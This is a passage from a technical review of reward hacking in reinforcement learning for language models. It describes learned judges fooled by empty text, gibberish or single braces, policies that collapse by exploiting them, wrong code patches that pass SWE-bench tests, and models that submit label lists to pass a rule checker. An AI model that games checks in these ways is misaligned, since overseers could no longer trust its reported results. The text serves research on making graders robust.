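| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The highest false acceptance rate matters more for training than the average, because a policy can exploit a grader with just one response that it wrongly accepts. General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned to check answers, accepted one stock opening on 87% of AIME problems but almost never accepted a comma or a full stop on them. Acceptance rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on one general test set and 28.2% on AIME problems. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4% on AIME problems and 17.6% on school arithmetic.

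An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these errors. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 normal responses. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, false acceptances were rarest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model was a poor judge of normal responses. They rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response. In line with this, leaving the question out of the prompt cut the 72-billion model's average false-acceptance rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On one of the general test sets, however, the rate fell only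 from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the hypothesis explains at most part of the weakness. Many responses to general questions also can't be graded without seeing the question.

### Hardened judges

Training data for judges consists mostly of full attempts at a problem, so it rarely includes empty text labelled "wrong". Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 such examples, all opening sentences cut from longer solutions, to 160,000 existing judgements and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and it agreed with human graders on normal responses about as well as the best alternatives.

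Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 judgements. Other researchers had already trained a judge from the same model on those judgements alone, and its false-acceptance rate averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model without this training. Its worst rate was 11.5%, so the new examples mainly helped in the cases where the rate was still high.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against their hardened judges, and a policy may find text that a fixed list omits. Li, Wu and Liu did train policies against judges in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise. With an ordinary judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps. Hardening the judge by fine-tuning it on text it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the ordinary judge across two datasets, but a new search still found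 text that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The training runs used only one pairing of policy and judge.

### A better test score and a worse reward

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, examined whether a more accurate judge provides a better reward. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to decide whether an answer matches a reference, then tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

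The researchers then trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using the model to re-grade any answer the checker rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions, and these grades served as an "oracle" reward, a stand-in for the intended reward. For about 450 steps, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward. With the fine-tuned model, the training reward then surged, the oracle reward eventually fell steeply, and accuracy on benchmarks collapsed. With the original model, the two rewards stayed close.

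Fine-tuning also lowered the best checkpoint's average accuracy on six benchmarks, from 57.3% with the original model to 55.6% with the fine-tuned one. With the checker alone, it was 55.0%.

Most of the policy's outputs that the fine-tuned model wrongly accepted were either a single symbol, such as a brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

GPT-4o is itself a learned grader. Huang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators on 1,000 responses and found a kappa of 0.93, but these were ordinary responses, not the strange outputs of a collapsing policy. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted some empty text. If it also did so here, the oracle reward was too high late in the run and the real decline was steeper. The evidence of a collapse therefore does not depend on the oracle being perfect.

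Static tests of robustness predicted which judge would be hacked no better than tests of accuracy did. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on each judge. Fine-tuning raised the model's acceptance of near-empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered its acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, and the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge exploited both. The original model accepted more than 20% of each kind, yet training against it produced no visible hacking. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original model's errors, in which case a stronger policy might succeed against the same judge.

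### Verdicts with and without written reasoning

One learned grader in the same study, xVerify, did well in both static tests and training. It is a language model fine-tuned to give a verdict directly. Huang and colleagues call such models discriminative, and they call models that write out their reasoning before judging generative. In the static tests, the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds of misleading answer. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the gap between training reward and oracle reward stayed below 0.004 and did not grow. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7%, at least as high as in the other runs on the same data.

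Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunities to affect the verdict, and that training on right-or-wrong decisions encourages a model to ignore irrelevant features. Both explanations are plausible, but they do not show that only judges that reason in writing have this weakness.

The highest false-acceptance rates in Zhao and colleagues' table belong to judges that replied with a bare YES or NO. When the researchers let four judges reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, the rates changed a great deal but in no consistent direction. Across the five test sets, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On AIME problems, Llama-3-8B's rate dropped from 82% to about 8%. The two process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested don't write reasoning either, and policies exploited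 both.

Training a judge to give verdicts may matter more than having it skip written reasoning. The most resistant judges, xVerify and the hardened models, were fine-tuned on labelled judgements and give their verdicts directly. General-Verifier and Huang and colleagues' own verifier had similar fine-tuning but reason first, and both had serious weaknesses. None of these experiments trained the same model on the same judgements with and without written reasoning, so the effects of training and reasoning are hard to separate.

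xVerify also had an easier task than a process reward model, because it compares an answer with a reference and does not have to assess an argument unaided. Its good result in training comes from a policy of one size, which may have been too weak to find whatever errors it has. The result shows that a learned grader can survive training that ruins another, but it gives no assurance about stronger policies.

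Not all learned graders accept too many wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but also rejected many correct ones. The wrong responses were artificially corrupted solutions, so the test did not measure how often the model accepts wrong text that a policy has learned to write.

### Judges tested in 2026

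The judges in Zhao and colleagues' table date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates may not apply to the stronger models released since. Gupta and Joshi survey several 2026 studies of more capable judges on tasks without a single correct answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues found that policies hacked judges of every size that did not write out their reasoning. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write text that also fooled the separate "gold" judge meant to measure true quality. They reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. Reasoning judges may have been harder to exploit in obvious ways, but they made the hacking in this study more difficult to detect.

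Mahmoud and colleagues report a more favourable result for strong judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judges gave credit for each criterion a response met in a list, called a rubric. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges that compared whole responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria left out much of what made a response good.

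Using several strong judges together gives less protection than the same number of independent judges would. Kohli found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined verdict was worth about two independent votes. Similar errors also limit ensembles of reward models.

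## Why an exact check ignores fluent writing

A program that compares final answers gives no reward to a response that is only a colon, because the response contains no answer to compare. It also gives no credit for a confident tone or tidy algebra. This resistance to fluent writing depends on premises that can fail independently.

### The argument

For a checker that compares final answers, there are five premises:

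1. The verdict depends only on the answer that the checker extracts from the response.
2. The reference answer is right.
3. The comparison is sound, so it never treats a wrong answer as equal to the reference.
4. The policy cannot alter the extraction, the reference or the program.
5. Matching the reference is what the designer wants.

If all five conditions hold, two responses with the same extracted answer get the same reward regardless of style, and only responses that do what the designer wants get any reward.

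Only two of these premises are needed for equal answers to earn equal rewards: the verdict depends on the extracted answer alone, and the policy cannot tamper with the checker. After extraction, the checker then performs the same calculation on the same input, even if the answer key is wrong. To ensure that wrong answers earn nothing, the key must be correct and the comparison sound. The last premise makes the proxy reward match the intended one.

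Tampering is mainly a danger for coding agents that can edit their own tests. A policy that only writes a text answer usually has no such access.

### One problem, three responses

Suppose the problem is to count the squares of every size on an 8 × 8 chessboard. The answer is 204.

| Response | Extracted answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 64 squares of the smallest size, 49 of the next size and so on down to 1, then adds them | 204 | 1 |
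| Argues elegantly but falsely that each square matches one way of choosing 4 objects from 10 | 210 | 0 |
| Gibberish that ends in 204 | 204 | 1 |

A reward model might give the elegant argument the highest score, but the checker gives it zero as long as its answer is 210, however the argument is rewritten.

However, the gibberish gets the same reward as the sound solution. If these three responses formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, so training would reinforce the gibberish and the sound solution equally. Gibberish stays rare only because it seldom ends in the right number. If gibberish is right once in 1,000 attempts and careful counting is right 900 times, the average reward for careful counting is 900 times as high.

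A style can still become more common if it accompanies right answers. For example, if responses that double-check their sums are right more often, training makes double-checking more common, because GRPO reinforces the whole response. Training does not consistently reinforce or discourage a habit that has no effect on the answer. Fluent writing therefore earns reward only if it helps the policy reach the right answer.

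Careless writing can lose reward, because the checker has to find the answer in the text. If it takes the last number in the response, and a correct answer of 204 is followed by "I checked this in 2 ways", it extracts 2 and marks the response wrong. A badly designed extraction rule can also reward responses that don't solve the problem. If the checker accepted any response that contained the reference answer somewhere, a policy could earn reward by listing every number from 0 to 999.

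### Determinism, soundness and indifference to style

Determinism alone doesn't explain this resistance. A frozen reward model always gives the same text the same score, because its weights don't change, and policies exploit it anyway. A language-model judge also repeats its verdicts if it always picks the most likely next token. Huang and colleagues ran most of their judges this way when they tested them on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. On average, 16% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted were wrong. Determinism can even help a policy exploit such mistakes, because a wrong response that earns a reward once will earn it every time.

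Conversely, a random test can be very hard to exploit. Suppose the task is to multiply two matrices, A and B, and the policy submits a matrix C as the product. Freivalds' test, published in 1977, checks C without repeating the multiplication. The grader draws a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C if they are equal. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary method of computing the product.

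A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, AB − C has a column with a nonzero entry. Switching the entry of r that multiplies this column between 0 and 1 changes (AB − C)r, so at most one of any two vectors that differ only in that entry can give zero and let the error pass. The chance of accepting a wrong product is therefore at most one half per trial. For example, if only the bottom-right entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is wrong, the check misses the error with (0, 0) and (1, 0) and catches it with (0, 1) and (1, 1). After 20 independent trials, the chance is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

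DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run included about 5.3 million graded responses. If they had all been wrong matrix products, this test would have accepted, on average, at most about five. Resubmitting a wrong matrix that had been accepted would almost certainly earn nothing, because the grader draws new vectors each time.

Making the test deterministic would weaken it. If the grader always used the vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, it would check only the first column of C. The policy could then put anything in the other columns.

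What matters more is whether the grader is sound, and determinism has no bearing on that:

| Grader | Deterministic | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model with a pass mark | Yes | No | No |
| Freivalds' test with 20 trials | No | Almost | Yes |
| Exact string match with a correct key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that accepts everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Program that rejects everything | Yes | Yes | No |

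Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A checker that crashes on every input is also sound if a crash counts as a rejection. For this reason, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four checkers for mathematical answers, counts crashes separately from rejections.

When a checker ignores style, developers have far fewer possible errors to look for. Ignoring style doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a program that accepts everything also ignores style. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a developer can run the comparison on all 1,000 and find every mistake. Nobody can test a reward model this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰ possible responses of just 30 tokens. The extraction step is the harder part of an answer checker to test because it still has to handle arbitrary text.

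### What soundness guarantees

If a checker never accepts a wrong response, every reward goes to a correct one. The policy is therefore correct at least as often as it earns a reward, no matter how far it has moved from the starting model. An average reward of 0.8 means that at least 80% of its responses are correct. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong responses, a weaker guarantee remains:

share of correct responses ≥ average reward × precision

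Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. With an average reward of 0.8 and a precision of 99%, at least 79.2% of the responses are correct. This bound holds only if the 99% applies to the current policy's responses, so a learned grader's good test results give little protection once the policy has changed.

Even with this guarantee, a sound checker can still be hackable in the formal sense. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, it is unhackable over all possible policies only if it ranks them exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A single prompt with three possible responses shows why. A policy's average reward is the sum of the responses' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Every policy is then a point in a triangle, and policies with equal average reward lie on parallel straight lines. If the lines for the proxy reward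 and the intended reward run in different directions, some small change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended reward.

A single false rejection is enough to make a checker hackable. Suppose the answer key has "1/2" and a sound checker wrongly rejects "0.5". A policy that always answers "0.5" has an intended reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that answers "1/2" half the time and "2/3" the rest of the time has 0.5 for both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended reward, so the checker is hackable.

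Training is unlikely to stop at the second policy, because answering "1/2" every time earns more. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. They are much less concerned about complex behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high intended reward, which training would probably never find. They also stress that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest possible reward, or only nearly deterministic ones. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward. Language models give every token some probability, so they resemble the general case more than the finite one. But a network of fixed size cannot represent every possible mixture of responses, so we can't tell from the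 theorem whether a particular model could hack a particular checker.

### Is exact match unhackable?

Under the formal definition, an exact-match check is certain to be unhackable only if it never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, and the designer wants nothing more than a match with the answer key. The proxy and the intended reward are then the same. People who call exact checks unhackable usually use the word more loosely.

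Gupta and Joshi attribute this claim about exact match to the developers of the PRIME training method. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), which introduced the method, describes learned process reward models as "particularly vulnerable to reward hacking" because collecting step labels during training costs too much. PRIME instead updates its process reward model from the policy's own responses and labels for their final outcomes, so errors in those labels would also affect the learned rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* similarly assumes that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact".

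Gupta and Joshi object that "a verifier is not an oracle". *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, accepts part of each position. It says that a program that checks whether tests pass "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", but also that "verifiable is not the same as un-gameable". Verma thinks what matters is how closely the check matches the goal.

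One of Verma's search agents was rewarded only for the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the reference, which a program can calculate exactly. The agent learned to make excessive tool calls, and training collapsed. The calculation was correct, but the designer wanted more than matching words, and the score did not depend on whether the agent had found support for its answer or how many searches it had made. Verma rates this gap between the score and the designer's goal as low for mathematical answers, medium for search questions and high for filling in web forms. These ratings reflect one practitioner's experience and are not measurements.

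### Where a program can decide correctness

A comparison can be both sound and complete only if some algorithm can decide whether any given answer is correct. For whole numbers, the checker removes commas and leading zeros, then compares the digits. It can compare fractions by cross-multiplying: 1/2 equals 3/6 because 1 × 6 = 2 × 3. Both procedures always finish and give the right result.

Algebraic expressions are harder to check. A program can decide whether two polynomials are equal by expanding them, as with (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. It can also evaluate both at a random value of x and compare the results. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 values, so a random whole number between 1 and a million will give different results at least 99.999% of the time. As with Freivalds' test, the chance of a false acceptance is so small that the randomness does no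 harm.

Once expressions can include functions such as sines and exponentials, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two of them are equal. In 1968, Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and the logarithm of 2, using addition, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. He proved that no algorithm can decide for every such expression whether it equals zero for all values of x. This result also covers equality, because two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere.

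A checker for such expressions can reject undecided cases, in which case it remains sound but rejects some correct answers. If it instead accepts expressions that agree at a few values, it may accept wrong answers. The problem seldom arises in school and competition mathematics, where most answers are numbers or simple formulas.

Computer programs pose a more fundamental difficulty. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a given specification on every input, unless all programs meet the specification or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then squares its own input. The new program would work if P stops and fail otherwise, so we could use the checker to decide whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide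 this for all programs.

Developers therefore test submitted programs on a limited number of inputs. One failed test can show that a program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail on untested inputs.

Checking a formal proof is much easier than either of these tasks. A proof is a finite text, and every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can always decide whether the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be far harder. No algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, although a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists. In reinforcement learning, the policy searches for the proof, and the checker only has to verify the result.

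A developer can use the same division of labour to get around Rice's theorem, by requiring the policy to submit a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. The checker can then always reach a verdict, because it checks the proof instead of deciding whether an arbitrary program is correct. The verdict covers only the specification as written.

### How often answer checkers accept wrong answers

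A sound comparison of numbers is possible in theory, but this doesn't show that the available software achieves it. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on four mathematical training sets. They drew 1,000 questions from each set, had models answer each question twice, and used GPT-4o to label the 8,000 responses. The precision figures come from the responses of one strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

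Huang and colleagues summarise the precision of all three checkers as above 99%. Their more detailed figures for the Hugging Face checker fall slightly below that on one set. The same test also covered learned graders, including General-Verifier and an ordinary Qwen model used as a judge:

| Training set | Hugging Face checker | General-Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
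| DeepscaleR | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| ORZ-Math | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 98.8% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

The differences between the checker and the learned graders are small. Because GPT-4o supplied the labels, some of the checker's apparent false acceptances may be labelling mistakes. On general science questions, the Hugging Face checker's precision was 98%, and the other two checkers' precision rounded to 100%.

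Precision on ordinary responses therefore can't explain why exact checks are harder to game. In Huang and colleagues' robustness test, General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of gibberish answers and 22.1% of wrong answers that began with a misleading phrase. The test did not include rule-based checkers, but a checker that compares answers with a reference number would accept gibberish only if its extraction or comparison were faulty.

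Their training runs give more direct evidence for exact checks. When the Hugging Face checker alone supplied the reward, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, unlike in the run with the fine-tuned judge. A stronger policy might still find errors in the checker that this one missed.

A checker with high precision can also have a noticeable false-acceptance rate when most responses are correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker accepts 750 responses with 99% precision. Seven or eight of the accepted responses are then wrong, so the checker has accepted nearly 4% of the 200 wrong responses.

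Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6%. The checker's result is strong, but it does not prove that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the sample contained 200 wrong answers, for example, a checker with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 1.5% could still have accepted none of them.

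### A checker that accepts near misses

Xin needed no labels because the audit used constructed answers whose correctness was already known. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, either preserving their meaning, so that a checker should accept them, or changing them so that it should reject them. Some checkers rejected correct answers just because they ended with a full stop, so a policy can still lose reward because of punctuation.

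Some of the changed answers were whole numbers that were off by one. Three of the four checkers rejected all of these. The fourth rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. This threshold can't be seen from its overall false-acceptance rate of 16%.

The cause was the checker's tolerance for rounding. The checker compares two answers first as strings, then as numbers, and finally with algebra software. The numerical comparison allows an error of one part in 10,000. If the reference answer is 204, the allowed error is about 0.02, so 205 fails. If the reference is 10,000, the allowed error is 1, so 10,001 passes. If it is a million, the allowed error is 100, so about 200 wrong whole numbers pass.

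This error is deterministic and easy to trigger. A policy trained on problems with large answers could learn to estimate them to within one part in 10,000 instead of calculating them exactly. More persuasive writing would not help it, because responses with the same estimate would get the same reward however well they were written. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would remove the problem.

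Xin did not train any policies, so we don't know how often a policy would exploit the tolerance. AIME answers are all below the threshold. The example still shows that using a program instead of a neural network does not guarantee that the comparison is sound.

### Wrong reference answers

Even a comparison that works correctly will reward wrong answers if the key is wrong. If the key to the chessboard problem were 210, the elegant false argument would earn 1 and the correct count would earn 0. A badly written response ending in 210 would also earn 1, so style would still make no difference.

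Gupta and Joshi collect several estimates of how common such errors are. They report that 11% of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical solutions. In one sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

None of these figures measures the share of wrong final answers in a mathematical answer key. The closest evidence is from Zhu and colleagues, who collected answers that a model had apparently got wrong, to use as deliberately false labels, and found that 16.4% were actually correct. Some had been marked wrong because the reference answer was incomplete, and others because the software failed to recognise an equivalent form. The figure therefore combines errors in the key with errors in the comparison,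 and it is a share of the answers marked wrong, not of the whole key.

The effect of errors in the answer key on training depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the errors are isolated, a policy can learn them only by seeing the same problems repeatedly, and what it learns will rarely help on other problems. If many answers in the key share a mistake, such as always rounding down when the question asks for the nearest whole number, the policy can learn the mistake as a rule and apply it to other problems like it.

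### Lucky guesses

A policy can also earn a reward by guessing, even if the key and the comparison are perfect. A random guess succeeds one time in four on a four-option multiple-choice question, and one time in 1,000 when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A model's guesses are not uniformly random, so it may succeed more often if it favours plausible numbers.

The answer format alone can determine whether most of a policy's reward comes from skill or luck. Suppose a policy can solve 2% of a set of hard problems and guesses at random on the rest. If the problems are multiple choice with four options, it earns a reward on 26.5% of them, and 92% of those rewards come from guesses. If the answers are three-digit numbers, it earns a reward on about 2.1%, and only about 5% of those rewards come from guesses.

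The answer format also affects how often GRPO has a correct response to reinforce. If all 16 responses in a group are random guesses, at least one will be right 99% of the time on a four-option question, but only 1.6% of the time on a question with a three-digit answer. On most multiple-choice questions, training will therefore reinforce some lucky guesses along with whatever reasoning preceded them. A confident explanation of option B earns the same reward as the bare letter, and both earn the full reward if B is correct.

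If the designer wants the reward to reflect sound reasoning as well, the checker needs help from a grader that assesses the reasoning.

*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that shares its name with the training method, uses such a reward. It multiplies two verdicts, each 0 or 1. The first is whether the final answer matches the reference, and the second is whether a judge finds the reasoning sound and consistent with the result. If a program supplies the first verdict, fooling the judge cannot earn a reward for a wrong answer. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, by contrast, the judge could overrule the checker's rejections, so a single brace could earn a reward. However, requiring both verdicts makes style matter again among responses with the right answer, because a judge that can be fooled decides which of them earn the reward.

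## Wrong work that passes unit tests and proof checkers

A unit test can compare a program's output with the expected answer exactly, and persuasive comments in the code don't affect the result. But a program usually has to work on every possible input, and a test suite contains only some of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. Rice's theorem means that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it handles all inputs correctly.

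A proof checker covers every case, but only for the formal statement someone wrote down, which can differ from what that person meant.

### Two wrong sorting programs

Suppose a policy has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the test suite runs it on (3, 1, 2), (5, 4) and the empty list. One wrong program goes through the list once and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. Another sorts the list but deletes repeated numbers. Both pass all three tests and earn the full reward.

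| Input | Correct result | One round of swaps | Deletes repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2), tested | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| (5, 4), tested | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |
| Empty list, tested | Empty list | Empty list | Empty list |
| (3, 2, 1), untested | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| (2, 1, 1), untested | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Testing (3, 2, 1) would expose only the first program, and testing (2, 1, 1) would expose only the second. Even if the suite included both lists, a program could pass by storing the five expected results and returning an empty list for any other input, and the same method works against any fixed suite.

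The choice of tests can matter more than their number. If the grader draws lists of ten random whole numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so 1,000 such tests have a 4% chance of exposing the program that deletes repeats. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 instead, a single list is almost certain to expose it. Freivalds' test for matrix products doesn't depend on such choices, because every wrong product fails at least half of the random checks on average, whereas a wrong program may fail on only one input in a billion.

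### How often wrong programs pass

In 2023, Liu and colleagues made the first well-known measurement of this problem by expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that the new tests lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests had therefore accepted many programs that failed on other inputs.

More recent work looks at changes to real software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from Python projects. Each task describes a problem to a coding agent, and the checker runs the project's tests on the agent's changes (its patch). The developers wrote those tests to check one particular patch and had no reason to anticipate every wrong alternative.

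In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for the parts of the program that the reference patch affects, including lines the earlier tests never ran. Next, a language model wrote wrong patches plausible enough to pass, and the researchers generated new tests to reject them. To avoid rejecting valid solutions, they had three language models vote on whether each altered patch was equivalent to the reference, and they loosened tests that failed equivalent patches.

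The process produced stronger tests for 50.2% of the tasks. The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The researchers also strengthened tests for a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which agents score much lower, and succeeded about as often. Harder tasks therefore don't necessarily come with better tests.

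In one of their examples, which concerns the website framework Django, the task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches failed when Yu and colleagues tested other kinds of password, such as whole numbers.

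The 19.78% figure depends on the new tests being right. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi cite, inspected programs that passed the original tests of another benchmark, MBPP, but failed extended ones, and found that only about half were wrong. If the same were true here, the share of wrong patches would be closer to 10%. But the new tests are also finite, so they may have missed some wrong patches.

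Agents that try to solve a task may never look for wrong patches that pass, but reinforcement learning favours any patch that passes. A deliberate search for wrong patches is therefore in some ways a better test of the checker. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed for 18.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt, and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

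Wrong programs pass much less often in some other settings. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had models repair programs with deliberately inserted bugs. It then resubmitted 216 repairs of competition programs that had passed the available tests but differed from the reference solution to LeetCode, a programming site with its own full set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.7%. Experienced programmers also examined 100 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests and found no errors.

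The authors suggest that the share is low because a repair starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for new mistakes. The four rejected repairs also made more unnecessary changes on average than the others, which fits this explanation, but four is a very small sample. For programs written from scratch, the paper cites 6.5% in a sample of 101. The tests probably matter too, because competition organisers design theirs to eliminate wrong solutions, whereas the SWE-bench tests come from ordinary software development.

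Some errors come from the software that runs the tests. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, compared two checkers on 20 small programs, 16 of them wrong. The weaker checker ran only the tests visible in the task and counted printing the expected text as a pass, and it accepted all 20 programs. The stricter checker added hidden tests and checked only the returned value, and it accepted just the four correct programs. Ray made the first checker weak on purpose, so the result shows how such faults work, not how common they are. In a separate set of 100 wrong programs, ignoring printed text reduced the number accepted from 55 to 26, and hidden tests reduced it to zero.

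### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also require something that the task didn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message. A correct program that words the message differently then gets no reward.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362.

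False rejections can become more common when a language model writes the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study with the automated attacker, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected even the reference patch. Yu and colleagues ran the reference patch on each new test, which catches this fault but misses tests that the reference passes only because of some incidental detail.

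Both kinds of error can affect the same benchmark at once. A score of 70% could include wrong patches that passed and omit correct patches that failed, and a reader could not detect either from the score alone.

### Lists of answers in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker that made no mistakes about the property it tested. Each task described a set of trains and their cars and labelled every train as eastbound or westbound. The model had to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applied the submitted rule to the trains and checked whether every label came out right. It did not compare the rule's text with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

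Some models submitted a list of the labels instead of a rule (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). The checker accepted the list because every label was correct, even though the list cannot be used to classify a new train. A less obvious version was written as a rule but named individual cars, so a train counted as eastbound if it contained one of them. Helff and colleagues suggest that training had encouraged models to conceal the shortcut, but a model could also have written the list as a rule simply because the task asked for one.

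To detect these answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but left their colours and other attributes unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The benchmark had 1,000 tasks, split equally across four difficulty levels.

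| Model | Trained with checker rewards | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on 250 hard tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | Presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
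| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Presumably not | 2% | 0 | 0 |

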